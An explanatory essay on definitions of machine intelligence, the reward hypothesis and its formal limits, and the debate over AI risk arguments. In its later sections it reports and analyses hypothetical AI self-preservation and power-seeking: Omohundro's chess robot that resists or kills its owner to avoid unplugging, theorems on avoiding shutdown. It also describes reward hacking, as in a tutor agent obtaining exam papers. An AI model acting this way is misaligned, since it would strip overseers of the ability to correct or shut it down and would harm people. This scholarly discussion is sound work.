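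Chollet also rejected the idea of one absolute scale of intelligence. People are good at finding short routes between points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet took this as evidence that human intelligence is broad but specialized, and wanted tests to use tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

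Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the measure to tasks of human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Their practical definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. This definition uses human performance as the standard, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid.

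Chollet's proposal has had more influence on testing, through a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts how many moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that number with human results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

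### Computation and reward

Legg and Hutter also left out limits on computing resources, which are central to bounded optimality. They considered adding such limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limits, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, the machines that used it would not be less intelligent for using it. Similarly, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

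Legg and Hutter's measure does not count differences in efficiency unless they affect the reward. This fairly reflects how people use the word "intelligence", but it makes the measure less useful to engineers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

Theorists are still looking for other routes to agents like AIXI. Earlier agents with comparable guarantees all built a model of their environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim (2026) describes an agent that instead predicts its future rewards directly, and proves that in the long run it comes within a small margin of the best possible performance. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training language models to predict huge amounts of text may approximate the predictive half of AIXI. Planning would still have to be added, and they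 call the argument incomplete.

Another objection is that the measure treats reward as part of the environment. Legg and Hutter admitted that this is odd, since the universe does not give rewards. An agent with full control over its own reward would set it to the maximum, which they compared to a person taking drugs. They thought a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes the need for reward by generalizing AIXI to maximize any continuous utility function. It is disputed whether this adds any goals that reward could not already express.

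## The hypothesis that every goal is reward maximization

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected total of a number, called the reward, that an agent receives at each step. McCarthy's advice taker stored the goal of being at the airport as a sentence. Using reward, a designer could instead subtract one point for every minute until a taxi arrives there, which would also reward a faster trip.

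*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the hypothesis matters to AI. In 1998, McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If he was right, and every goal amounts to maximizing some reward, then a system that can learn to maximize any reward would be AI, and reinforcement learning would be sufficient for the whole field. Reinforcement learning might also be necessary, because a system that could achieve every kind of goal would have to maximize reward at least implicitly.

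McCarthy's definition leaves open what it means for a system to have a goal. According to a reader's notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, titled *Rich Sutton*, Sutton adopted Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when treating it as if it has one is a useful way to understand it.

### Hunger and the abilities of a squirrel

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a stronger claim about what happens when an agent pursues a reward. Its hypothesis is that intelligence, with all its associated abilities, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward.

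"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is for avoiding hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, pick them up, decide where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and mislead other animals about them to prevent theft. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve this one goal, and none of them needs a separate reward. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might end up learning about tides, quarrying stone and founding a company.

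A designer can encourage an ability by rewarding it directly, for example by giving points for grammatical sentences. Silver and colleagues claimed that many different rewards would lead to much the same abilities if the environment was rich enough. Their best evidence was AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing, and nothing before the end. It discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead. Legg and Hutter had measured intelligence across a huge range of environments, but Silver and colleagues thought a single environment could produce general intelligence if it was as complicated as the natural world.

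Part of the hypothesis is close to a truism. If only an agent with a good memory can get the highest reward, then the agent that gets it must have a good memory. The riskier claim is that agents will acquire such abilities in practice by trial and error. Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee of how much experience this would take. They also accepted that some knowledge has to be there from the start, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. Go is a fairly easy test of this claim, because a program can play as many games as it needs and the rules determine who won.

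### Three acceptable policies and a fourth

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested the weaker claim, that rewards can express any goal. In its setup, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. The paper considered only Markov rewards, which are standard in reinforcement learning and depend on the latest step alone.

Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a bedroom, and can use a quiet brush or a loud vacuum in each. A policy assigns one tool to each room. Alice considers all the policies equally good except using the vacuum in both rooms, which she considers worse. Let the kitchen rewards be *a* for the brush and *b* for the vacuum, and the bedroom rewards *c* for the brush and *d* for the vacuum.

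| Kitchen | Bedroom | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | Brush | a + c | Yes |
| Brush | Vacuum | a + d | Yes |
| Vacuum | Brush | b + c | Yes |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | b + d | No |

The two policies with the brush in the kitchen tie only if *c* equals *d*, and the two with the brush in the bedroom tie only if *a* equals *b*. But then *b* + *d* equals *a* + *c*, so using the vacuum in both rooms is also optimal. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, does not change the argument.

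Alice can solve this problem if she gives up the tie. With 1 point for the brush and 0 for the vacuum, the policies score 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. But no choice of rewards works if she wants the robot to use each tool in exactly one room. The two policies she wants score a + d and b + c, for a total of a + b + c + d. The other two policies have the same total, so the two she wants cannot both score higher than both of the others.

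This limitation is less serious in practice than it sounds, because Alice has two ways to work around it. She could choose one acceptable policy and make it the only optimal one, since a Markov reward can always do this for a single fixed policy, though she still cannot express that either of two policies is acceptable and all others are not. She could also give the robot a memory of the last tool it used and reward it for switching.

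Tasks with no suitable reward also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. Rewards were harder to find when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be working in.

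### Fairness, caution and a way back

Skalse and Abate's *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022) extends the criticism to three kinds of goal that people often have. In a fuller version, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), they define a task as a ranking of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so a reward also needs to rank the others correctly.

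Skalse and Abate proved that when a goal combines several objectives, a Markov reward can rank policies the same way only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those objectives. Suppose a robot hands out ten meals to two people, Ann and Ben, and a policy's score is the expected number of meals for whoever can expect fewer. Always serving Ann scores 0, and so does always serving Ben. Picking one of them at random for each meal scores 5, since each can expect five meals. But under any weighted sum, the random policy scores halfway between the other two, so it cannot beat both. A Markov reward generally cannot express rules such as "safety first, with speed only to break ties" either.

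People are also often cautious. Most would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth $1 million on average. Economists explain this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount of money increases. Skalse and Abate proved that, under the usual discounting, no Markov reward can in general apply such a function to an agent's total reward. It can only rescale the total or add a constant. A cautious agent's choice may depend on how much it has already won, which a Markov reward does not depend on.

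Their last kind of goal, which they call modal, concerns what an agent could do. An example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A robot can satisfy this without ever going back, but violates it by going through a door that locks behind it. If the designer knows the building, a reward can penalize every place with no way back. Those places differ between buildings, however, and Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward expresses such a goal in every environment.

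The 2022 paper's title is stronger than its theorems justify. Skalse and Abate note that specialized reinforcement-learning algorithms can already handle some tasks of each kind. If rewards can depend on the whole history, they can also represent curved utility functions. For an agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings, increasing those winnings from 0 to 9 would earn a reward of 3, and increasing them from 9 to 16 would earn 1 more. Silver and colleagues may have meant this when they wrote that a reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Sutton's sentence does not specify how much of the past a reward may depend on.

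### A fifth axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues set out to state exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treated a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the utility it adds. The hypothesis is then trivially true, but calculating the reward may require a complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference.

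The axiom is easiest to understand without discounting. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether someone gets a wonderful holiday or a dull one. Before the toss, they have to choose which of the two will begin with an hour in a queue. Either way, they have a 50% chance of queuing and a 50% chance of each holiday, so the axiom requires them to be indifferent. They violate the axiom if they think a queue would spoil a wonderful holiday more than a dull one.

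In the general version, each step *t* has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. Putting that step in front of any two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they match a utility function of this form:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here *t*·*h* is step *t* followed by history *h*, r(*t*) is the reward for the step, and an empty history has a utility of 0. Utility equals the present reward plus the discounted utility of what follows. Suppose a taxi's next step has a reward of −2 and a discount of 0.9, and may lead to a trip worth 50 or one worth 30. The two histories are worth −2 + 0.9 × 50 = 43 and −2 + 0.9 × 30 = 25. The trips differ by 20, but the histories differ by 18, because the discount multiplies the difference by 0.9. Applying the formula at every step gives the discounted sum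 of rewards that reinforcement-learning systems learn to increase.

The discount can vary from step to step. A discount of 0 means nothing afterwards counts, as when a game ends. But an earlier step can never reverse a preference between later ones. Someone who prefers fish to steak for dinner, unless they had fish for lunch, breaks the axiom. A designer can often fix this by treating "fish after fish" as a different meal.

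### Goals that break the conditions

| Goal | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Promote justice and mercy, with no way to rank them | Completeness |
| Put safety first and use speed only to break ties | Continuity |
| Earn as much as possible within an average emissions limit | Independence, and sometimes continuity |
| Avoid variation in the total, even if the average is lower | Independence and the fifth axiom |
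| Use each tool in exactly one room | The fifth axiom |
| Always be able to go back | The assumption that goals concern only what happens |

The emissions limit shows how a sensible goal can break independence. Suppose a taxi company must keep its average emissions at or below 10 units a day. Plan A earns 4 and emits 10, while plan B earns 10 and emits 12, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and emits 8. An equal mix of A and C earns 2 and emits 9 on average, while an equal mix of B and C earns 5 and emits 10. Both mixes are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B.

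Researchers disagree about which axiom cautious goals violate. In Bowling and colleagues' example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If variation carries a large enough penalty, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues blame the fifth axiom and suggest keeping a richer record of the past. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite Allais and blame the independence axiom for ruling out risk-sensitive goals.

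This example seems to violate both independence and the fifth axiom. A guaranteed 2 is better than a guaranteed 1, so independence requires preferring an equal chance of 1 or 2 to a guaranteed 1. The penalty on variation reverses that preference. But a cautious person with a curved utility function for money satisfies independence and usually violates only the fifth axiom. A memory of past winnings can therefore accommodate ordinary caution, but not every dislike of variation.

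The goal of being able to go back does not fit the framework, because the framework defines goals only in terms of a robot's history. Two robots in different buildings could have identical histories even though only one of them could have gone back.

### Do goals have to satisfy the axioms?

Many experiments have shown that people break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it well. This reply works well if people are making mistakes, but less well if their preferences are incomplete, because then they may have no ranking to state.

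*Three Dogmas* concentrates on incomplete preferences. Its example is a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which may have no common unit of value. An agent that has to choose between them will still choose one, so its designer has a practical reason to rank them, but that ranking may not have been part of the original goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not reject the reward hypothesis, and admit that it is "not deserving of the title 'dogma' at all". They want designers to know what they give up when they write a reward, and to consider alternatives such as constraints and goals stated in logic.

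The other two dogmas in "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" are modeling environments more carefully than agents and treating learning as finding a solution and then stopping. The paper argues that reinforcement learning should become the scientific study of agents, which it describes as close to Russell and Norvig's aim for AI.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argued against the stronger hypothesis. Silver and colleagues had expected a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness to learn to recognize dirty utensils, and even to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replied that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Because a robot cannot safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill, someone would have to impose constraints, and check them again whenever a toddler or a parakeet joined the household.

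This is a strong objection to relying on a simple reward, but a weaker one to the claim that reward produces intelligence. A robot that could overcome a family's resistance would need considerable ability to perceive and plan. A designer could also include the constraints in the reward. Glukhov answers that part of the intelligence would then come from a person, and that a reward full of rules for particular situations is no longer the single simple goal that Silver and colleagues described.

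Glukhov also argued that criminals do not maximize reward, since many would earn more over a lifetime from legal work. Income may not be the reward they are pursuing, but a reward chosen after the fact is open to Newell's complaint about utilities. Glukhov saw the programme as a revival of behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had distinguished the two by pointing out that a reinforcement-learning agent can build and use an internal state, but Glukhov replied that even radical behaviourists had allowed for internal states.

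### Rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, applied these ideas to AI after language models. They argued that systems trained mainly on human text and ratings cannot go far beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn mostly from their own experience. Their example was AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of around a billion dollars.

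Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to depend on the results of an agent's actions, instead of on an expert's opinion of the actions beforehand. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's view of the recipe. Rewards could also come from exam results, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels.

They conceded that a single reward of this kind does not seem suited to an assistant that has to pursue whatever its user wants, so they suggested a neural network that would choose and combine signals for each goal. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user was. They noted in a footnote that one could regard the user's feedback as the single overall reward, which keeps the proposal consistent with Sutton's original hypothesis.

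This design avoids some of the limits that the theorems identify, because the reward can depend on the agent's past interactions with the user. But a user who cannot rank health against pleasure still has to express satisfaction in a form that the network can turn into one number. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an undated essay, objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain which signals should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. Skalse and Abate had raised the related problem that most existing methods learn a reward from human preferences and assume that a single Markov reward can represent them.

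Silver and Sutton thought that people could often correct a bad reward before it did serious harm, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that their proposal does not solve the problem of getting such agents to do what people want. User feedback will not always reveal a bad reward. For example, an AI Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results could obtain the exam paper in advance, and a student who passed might report being very satisfied.

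## Risk arguments that assume goal-directed agents

People can correct a bad reward in time, as Silver and Sutton hope, only if the agent lets them. Years earlier, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any goal would have a reason to resist correction. Their arguments use the vocabulary of rational agents and utility, but they also assume a goal-directed system, one that steers toward particular outcomes and adjusts its behaviour when obstacles appear. Russell and Norvig's definition does not include that assumption.

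### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation that Omohundro gave in Memphis in March 2008, illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

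1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible.
2. The robot can change its own software. A better search algorithm would help in every later game, so the robot has a reason to improve itself. A change that accidentally altered its goal would do lasting harm, so it also has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is.
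3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, as the money pump shows. The robot therefore removes its inconsistencies, until it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.
4. If someone changed its utility function to include checkers, it would play less chess. It therefore protects its utility function.
5. If someone turns it off, it wins no more games. It therefore protects itself.
6. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It therefore acquires resources.

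The checkers and the chess tutors come from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), in which Omohundro also argued that a robot could have a reason to kill its owner. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and can stop its owner from unplugging it by giving up five of them. It would win 995 games by resisting and none if unplugged. Nothing in its utility function counts against hurting the owner, so if the owner keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the owner. Similar reasoning leads it to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro did not think this was inevitable. He wanted designers to give such systems cooperative goals and society to build laws and enforcement around them.

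*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses the case for self-protection and records Omohundro's surprise that very smart people kept disputing it. The logic is hard to fault for a robot whose utility comes from playing chess, but it holds only if the robot values games it has not started, has a model of the world that includes its plug, and can act to keep itself plugged in. None of this is true of an ordinary chess program, which chooses among legal moves in the current game.

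Omohundro had a reason to expect AI systems to become consistent. Competitors in a market, or in nature, put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, but a system that can inspect its own design could look for every possible weakness and remove those that are easy to fix.

### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished two claims about intelligence, by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have no goal except to calculate the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

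Self-preservation is one of these. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom added that a program able to copy itself might have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as others kept working toward the same goal. Such a program might have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve itself. But an agent might also have reason to change its goals, for example to convince others that it will keep its side of a bargain.

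Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal looks easy to satisfy could have reason to acquire resources. Suppose an agent has to make 32 paperclips, success has a utility of 1, and the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. An inspection would raise this to 99.9%, adding 0.009 to expected utility. If the agent has nothing better to do and inspecting doesn't lower its utility, that gain is enough to justify building the inspection equipment. Each further inspection would add a smaller gain, so the agent would always have reason to continue. With a penalty of 0.01 for each inspection, the agent would stop at 99%. So would an agent that satisficed, in Simon's sense, with an aspiration level of 99%. A limited goal therefore doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, but the example assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and loses none by using resources.

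Bostrom limited the conclusion further by noting that agents without cheap technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may find that more resources are not worth the trouble. He also doubted that agents generally have a strong reason to remove inconsistencies. Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but that risk matters little to an agent that never bets. Bostrom's argument does not depend on agents removing inconsistencies, because it starts with an agent that already has a final goal.

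Some philosophers think nobody has established a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe. Money is useful for almost any human goal, but most people do not rob banks, because they would probably get caught and because they value things that a robbery would harm. To conclude that an agent will try to disempower humanity because more power would help it, one has to argue that it could expect to succeed and that nothing else it values counts against trying. Bostrom's reasons for expecting unlimited expansion apply mainly to a superintelligence without serious rivals, and much less to capable agents in general.

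### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuitions about power with proofs. They modeled a highly intelligent agent as an optimal policy in a Markov decision process, and said that optimal policies "tend" to take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions.

In a made-up example, a robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a switch that shuts it down for good. The right branch leads to a kitchen, a library and a garage, and the robot can stay in any of these rooms. Someone draws a random reward for each of the four end states from the same distribution, and the robot maximizes its average reward over the long run, so it should go wherever the reward is highest. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times in four.

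The theorem holds even if rewards are not drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 4, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the rooms in 18. Any assignment that makes shutdown best becomes one that makes the kitchen best if the two swap rewards. In general, if the end states on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger side as the smaller.

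Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it roughly by the average reward an agent could secure across many reward functions. If each reward in the example is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot can expect a reward of 0.5 after shutdown. It can expect 0.75 in the corridor, where it can still choose the best of three rooms, so going right counts as seeking power.

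The result also applies to staying in any other single place, so staying in the library is not optimal under most reward functions either. But the robot can pass through the library on its way elsewhere, whereas it can never leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown if the best end state is somewhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die at once or go on to reach thousands of other end states. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them do not resemble the game's real score.

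These proportions depend on how the model's designer divides the world into states. If the model distinguished three shutdown states, with the robot's arm raised, lowered or folded, each side would have three end states and the odds would be even. A realistic robot can presumably do far more while running than while off, so this objection weakens the exact numbers more than the tendency to avoid shutdown. The proportions also depend on how much the robot values later rewards. A robot that maximizes only its next reward compares shutdown with the corridor, and each is equally likely to be better.

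A more serious limitation is that developers do not choose reward functions at random. Someone who wants the robot to accept shutdown can give shutdown the highest reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They did not prove their conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

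Later work reduced some of these restrictions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli about decision-makers that could be redirected toward many goals. The paper notes that the theorem still concerns tendencies across possible goals and does not establish what any particular agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of the whole approach, argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

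### Does a clock protect itself?

All of these arguments concern systems that pursue goals, but Russell and Norvig used "agent" much more broadly. They wrote that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function", and treated an agent that has an explicit utility function as a special case. An observer can assign their clock a utility of 1 for every second in which its hands move correctly. By that measure the clock does as well as its available actions allow, yet it does nothing to stop someone from removing its battery.

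A careless argument for AI risk might therefore use "maximize" in two senses. It might say that advanced AI systems will be rational agents, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that a system that maximizes expected utility will try to stop people from turning it off. In the second claim, "maximize" means that an observer could describe the agent's choices with a utility function, which can be true even of a clock. In the conclusion, it means that the system looks for ways to bring about an outcome, which a clock doesn't do.

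Omohundro and Bostrom both assumed from the start that their agents had goals, so they did not make exactly this mistake. But Omohundro claimed that his argument covered almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those that researchers had discussed at the Memphis conference. To support that claim, he needed a reason to think that such systems would have the kind of goals he assumed.

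Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions it searches. More computing power would help the program find better moves, but could not extend its search to the possibility of being unplugged. This objection holds for existing chess programs, but not for a robot whose model of the world includes its owner.

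Defenders of the risk arguments have also pointed out that a program can gain resources without representing them. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close other programs. A chess program that learns how to search could acquire a habit of using up memory early in a game because it plays better once the other programs are closed. This scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how a program whose goal lies within its search space can still have effects outside it.

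### A robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the gap between utility and goals precise. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that every policy maximizes some utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever an agent does, it scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can score more. Shah's example was a robot that only twitches. To see why this robot would not defend itself, suppose that its utility also stays at 0 after any departure from twitching, so that it can't gain by departing once to score more later. Its owner is about to unplug it after the second step. The robot could keep twitching, or it could use the second step to block the owner and then twitch until step 1,000.

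| What the utility function counts | Keeps twitching | Blocks the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Following its usual behaviour without a break | 2 | 1 |
| The total number of twitches | 2 | 999 |

A robot that maximizes the number of twitches has a reason to resist being stopped, and Shah agreed that it would be dangerous. A robot that merely twitches has no such reason, yet it is also a perfect maximizer of expected utility. Describing a system as an expected utility maximizer therefore cannot by itself show that the system is dangerous.

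Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not help here, because an observer who watches a fixed policy in a predictable world sees no choices between lotteries. The remaining requirement is that the agent's preferences are not circular, and the observer can always meet it by ranking what happened above every alternative. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. They end up where they started with less money, but their preferences need not be circular, because they may have wanted a holiday.

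The requirement rules out more if the agent cares only about how things end. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a setting in which values depend on the state of the world at some final time. If an agent cares only about having more money at midnight, paying to trade in a circle is a mistake, because the pleasure of trading doesn't count toward its goal. However, this approach assumes that the agent cares about outcomes, which is the assumption in dispute.

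One reply to Shah is that a utility function is worth using only if it helps someone predict behaviour. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* similarly argues that if a system is worth modelling as an expected-utility maximizer, it will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. The utility function for the twitching robot is just a copy of its policy, so it doesn't help an observer predict what the robot will do. By contrast, an observer can use the short description "tries to win" to predict a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen. This argument is close to Dennett's intentional stance and gives a reasonable test for whether a system has goals, but it does not show that advanced AI systems will pass the test.

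### Do exploitable preferences disappear?

Grace accepted that every policy maximizes some utility function, but argued that coherence still matters. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, pressure toward it could make some behaviours more likely than others. A system can also look coherent from outside when its behaviour comes from conflicting preferences.

Grace's example is a program called Assistant-Bot that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it could have had for $5. If the program actually prefers to save its user's money, it has a reason to change how it weighs such offers, though an observer could instead suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence.

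Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying each other's company, and the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still for now, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agree.

A system might lose its inconsistencies by revising its own preferences, through a design or training process that rewards success, or by competing with more consistent systems. Grace expects the result to resemble the original system with less waste. If a system has no settled view on whether a red ball is worth 10 or 15 blue balls, it is more likely to end up valuing one at 12 than to start valuing some elaborate sequence of trades. Similarly, a company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them. Removing inconsistencies should therefore usually make a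 system better at pursuing outcomes.

This restores part of Omohundro's argument as a claim about probabilities. The claim applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, and Grace admitted it is unclear what would count as a preference inside a machine. The pressure may also be weak, since hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not stopped people from making the choices Allais described.

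The philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned whether the pressure favours expected-utility maximizers. Writers on AI risk had often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available to it unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that an agent loses anything by breaking the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that, but they rely on extra assumptions, and Thornley considered at least one of these probably false. The paper also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy it.

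Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in Rome with free breakfast and a week in Tokyo, and still has none if the Rome trip loses the breakfast. It has a ticket for Rome with breakfast, swaps it for Tokyo, then swaps Tokyo for Rome without breakfast, and ends up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Rome with breakfast, it refuses Rome without breakfast, and it never needs a general ranking of the two cities.

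Critics replied that an agent following this rule has in effect acquired a preference for Tokyo over Rome without breakfast, so its preferences become more complete as it makes choices. This describes its later behaviour fairly, but the agent does not start with a single ranking of everything, which could be useful for safety. Thornley later proposed training agents to have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown, so they would have no reason to give anything up to change the timing.

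### Would anyone build a goal-directed system?

Shah argued only that intelligence does not imply goal-directedness, and left open whether people would build goal-directed systems anyway. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists reasons to expect such systems, first their economic value and then the possibility that training produces them unintentionally.

The BDI delivery robot shows why goal-directed agents are useful. It found another route when a door was locked, and customers would prefer it to a robot that waits by the door. Developers who reward completed deliveries during training will favour robots that are good at getting around obstacles. A person reaching for the off switch is also an obstacle to a delivery, so the same training could favour robots that avoid being switched off.

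Training on results also answers the point about twitching. An agent that twitches, or pays to trade in circles, maximizes *some* utility function, but it will do badly on any task scored on later outcomes, so training should remove such behaviour. Defenders of the risk arguments consider the twitching robot irrelevant for this reason and because no developer is trying to build one.

This is a much better argument than one that relies on rationality alone, because it explains why a system would pursue outcomes. It is also easier to dispute, since it depends on what developers reward and which goals a system acquires in training. For example, a developer could reward a robot for finishing deliveries and penalize it for interfering with the off switch. Whether the penalty would still work in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

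Eric Drexler doubted that AI must be a single agent with broad, long-term goals to be useful. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A route planner, for example, searches for the best way to a destination, but nothing in that task gives it a reason to stop anyone from closing the app. Drexler argued that a collection of such services would not have to act like a single utility maximizer, even if it could do everything a superintelligent agent could.

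Grace similarly suggested that the market might favour systems that pursue goals only in a weak sense, without a utility maximizer's incentive to control everything. Both proposals show that a system can be useful without being an agent of the kind Omohundro described. But customers may prefer one system that does the whole job to combining services and approving every step themselves. Companies already go beyond bounded services and sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

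### Measuring goal-directedness

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, a way to measure it would be useful. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues, including Legg, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compared two explanations of how an object moves around a small grid, one treating it as a device that maps inputs directly to outputs and the other as an agent that optimizes something. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each explanation from the object's movements. By this standard, the twitching robot should probably count as a device, because describing it as an agent requires a complicated utility function and doesn't help predict what it will do.

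Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test for agents in 2022. Roughly, they defined agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a building so that the light switch now opens the door. A robot whose goal is to turn the lights on will learn to use another switch, while a timer will keep operating the old one.

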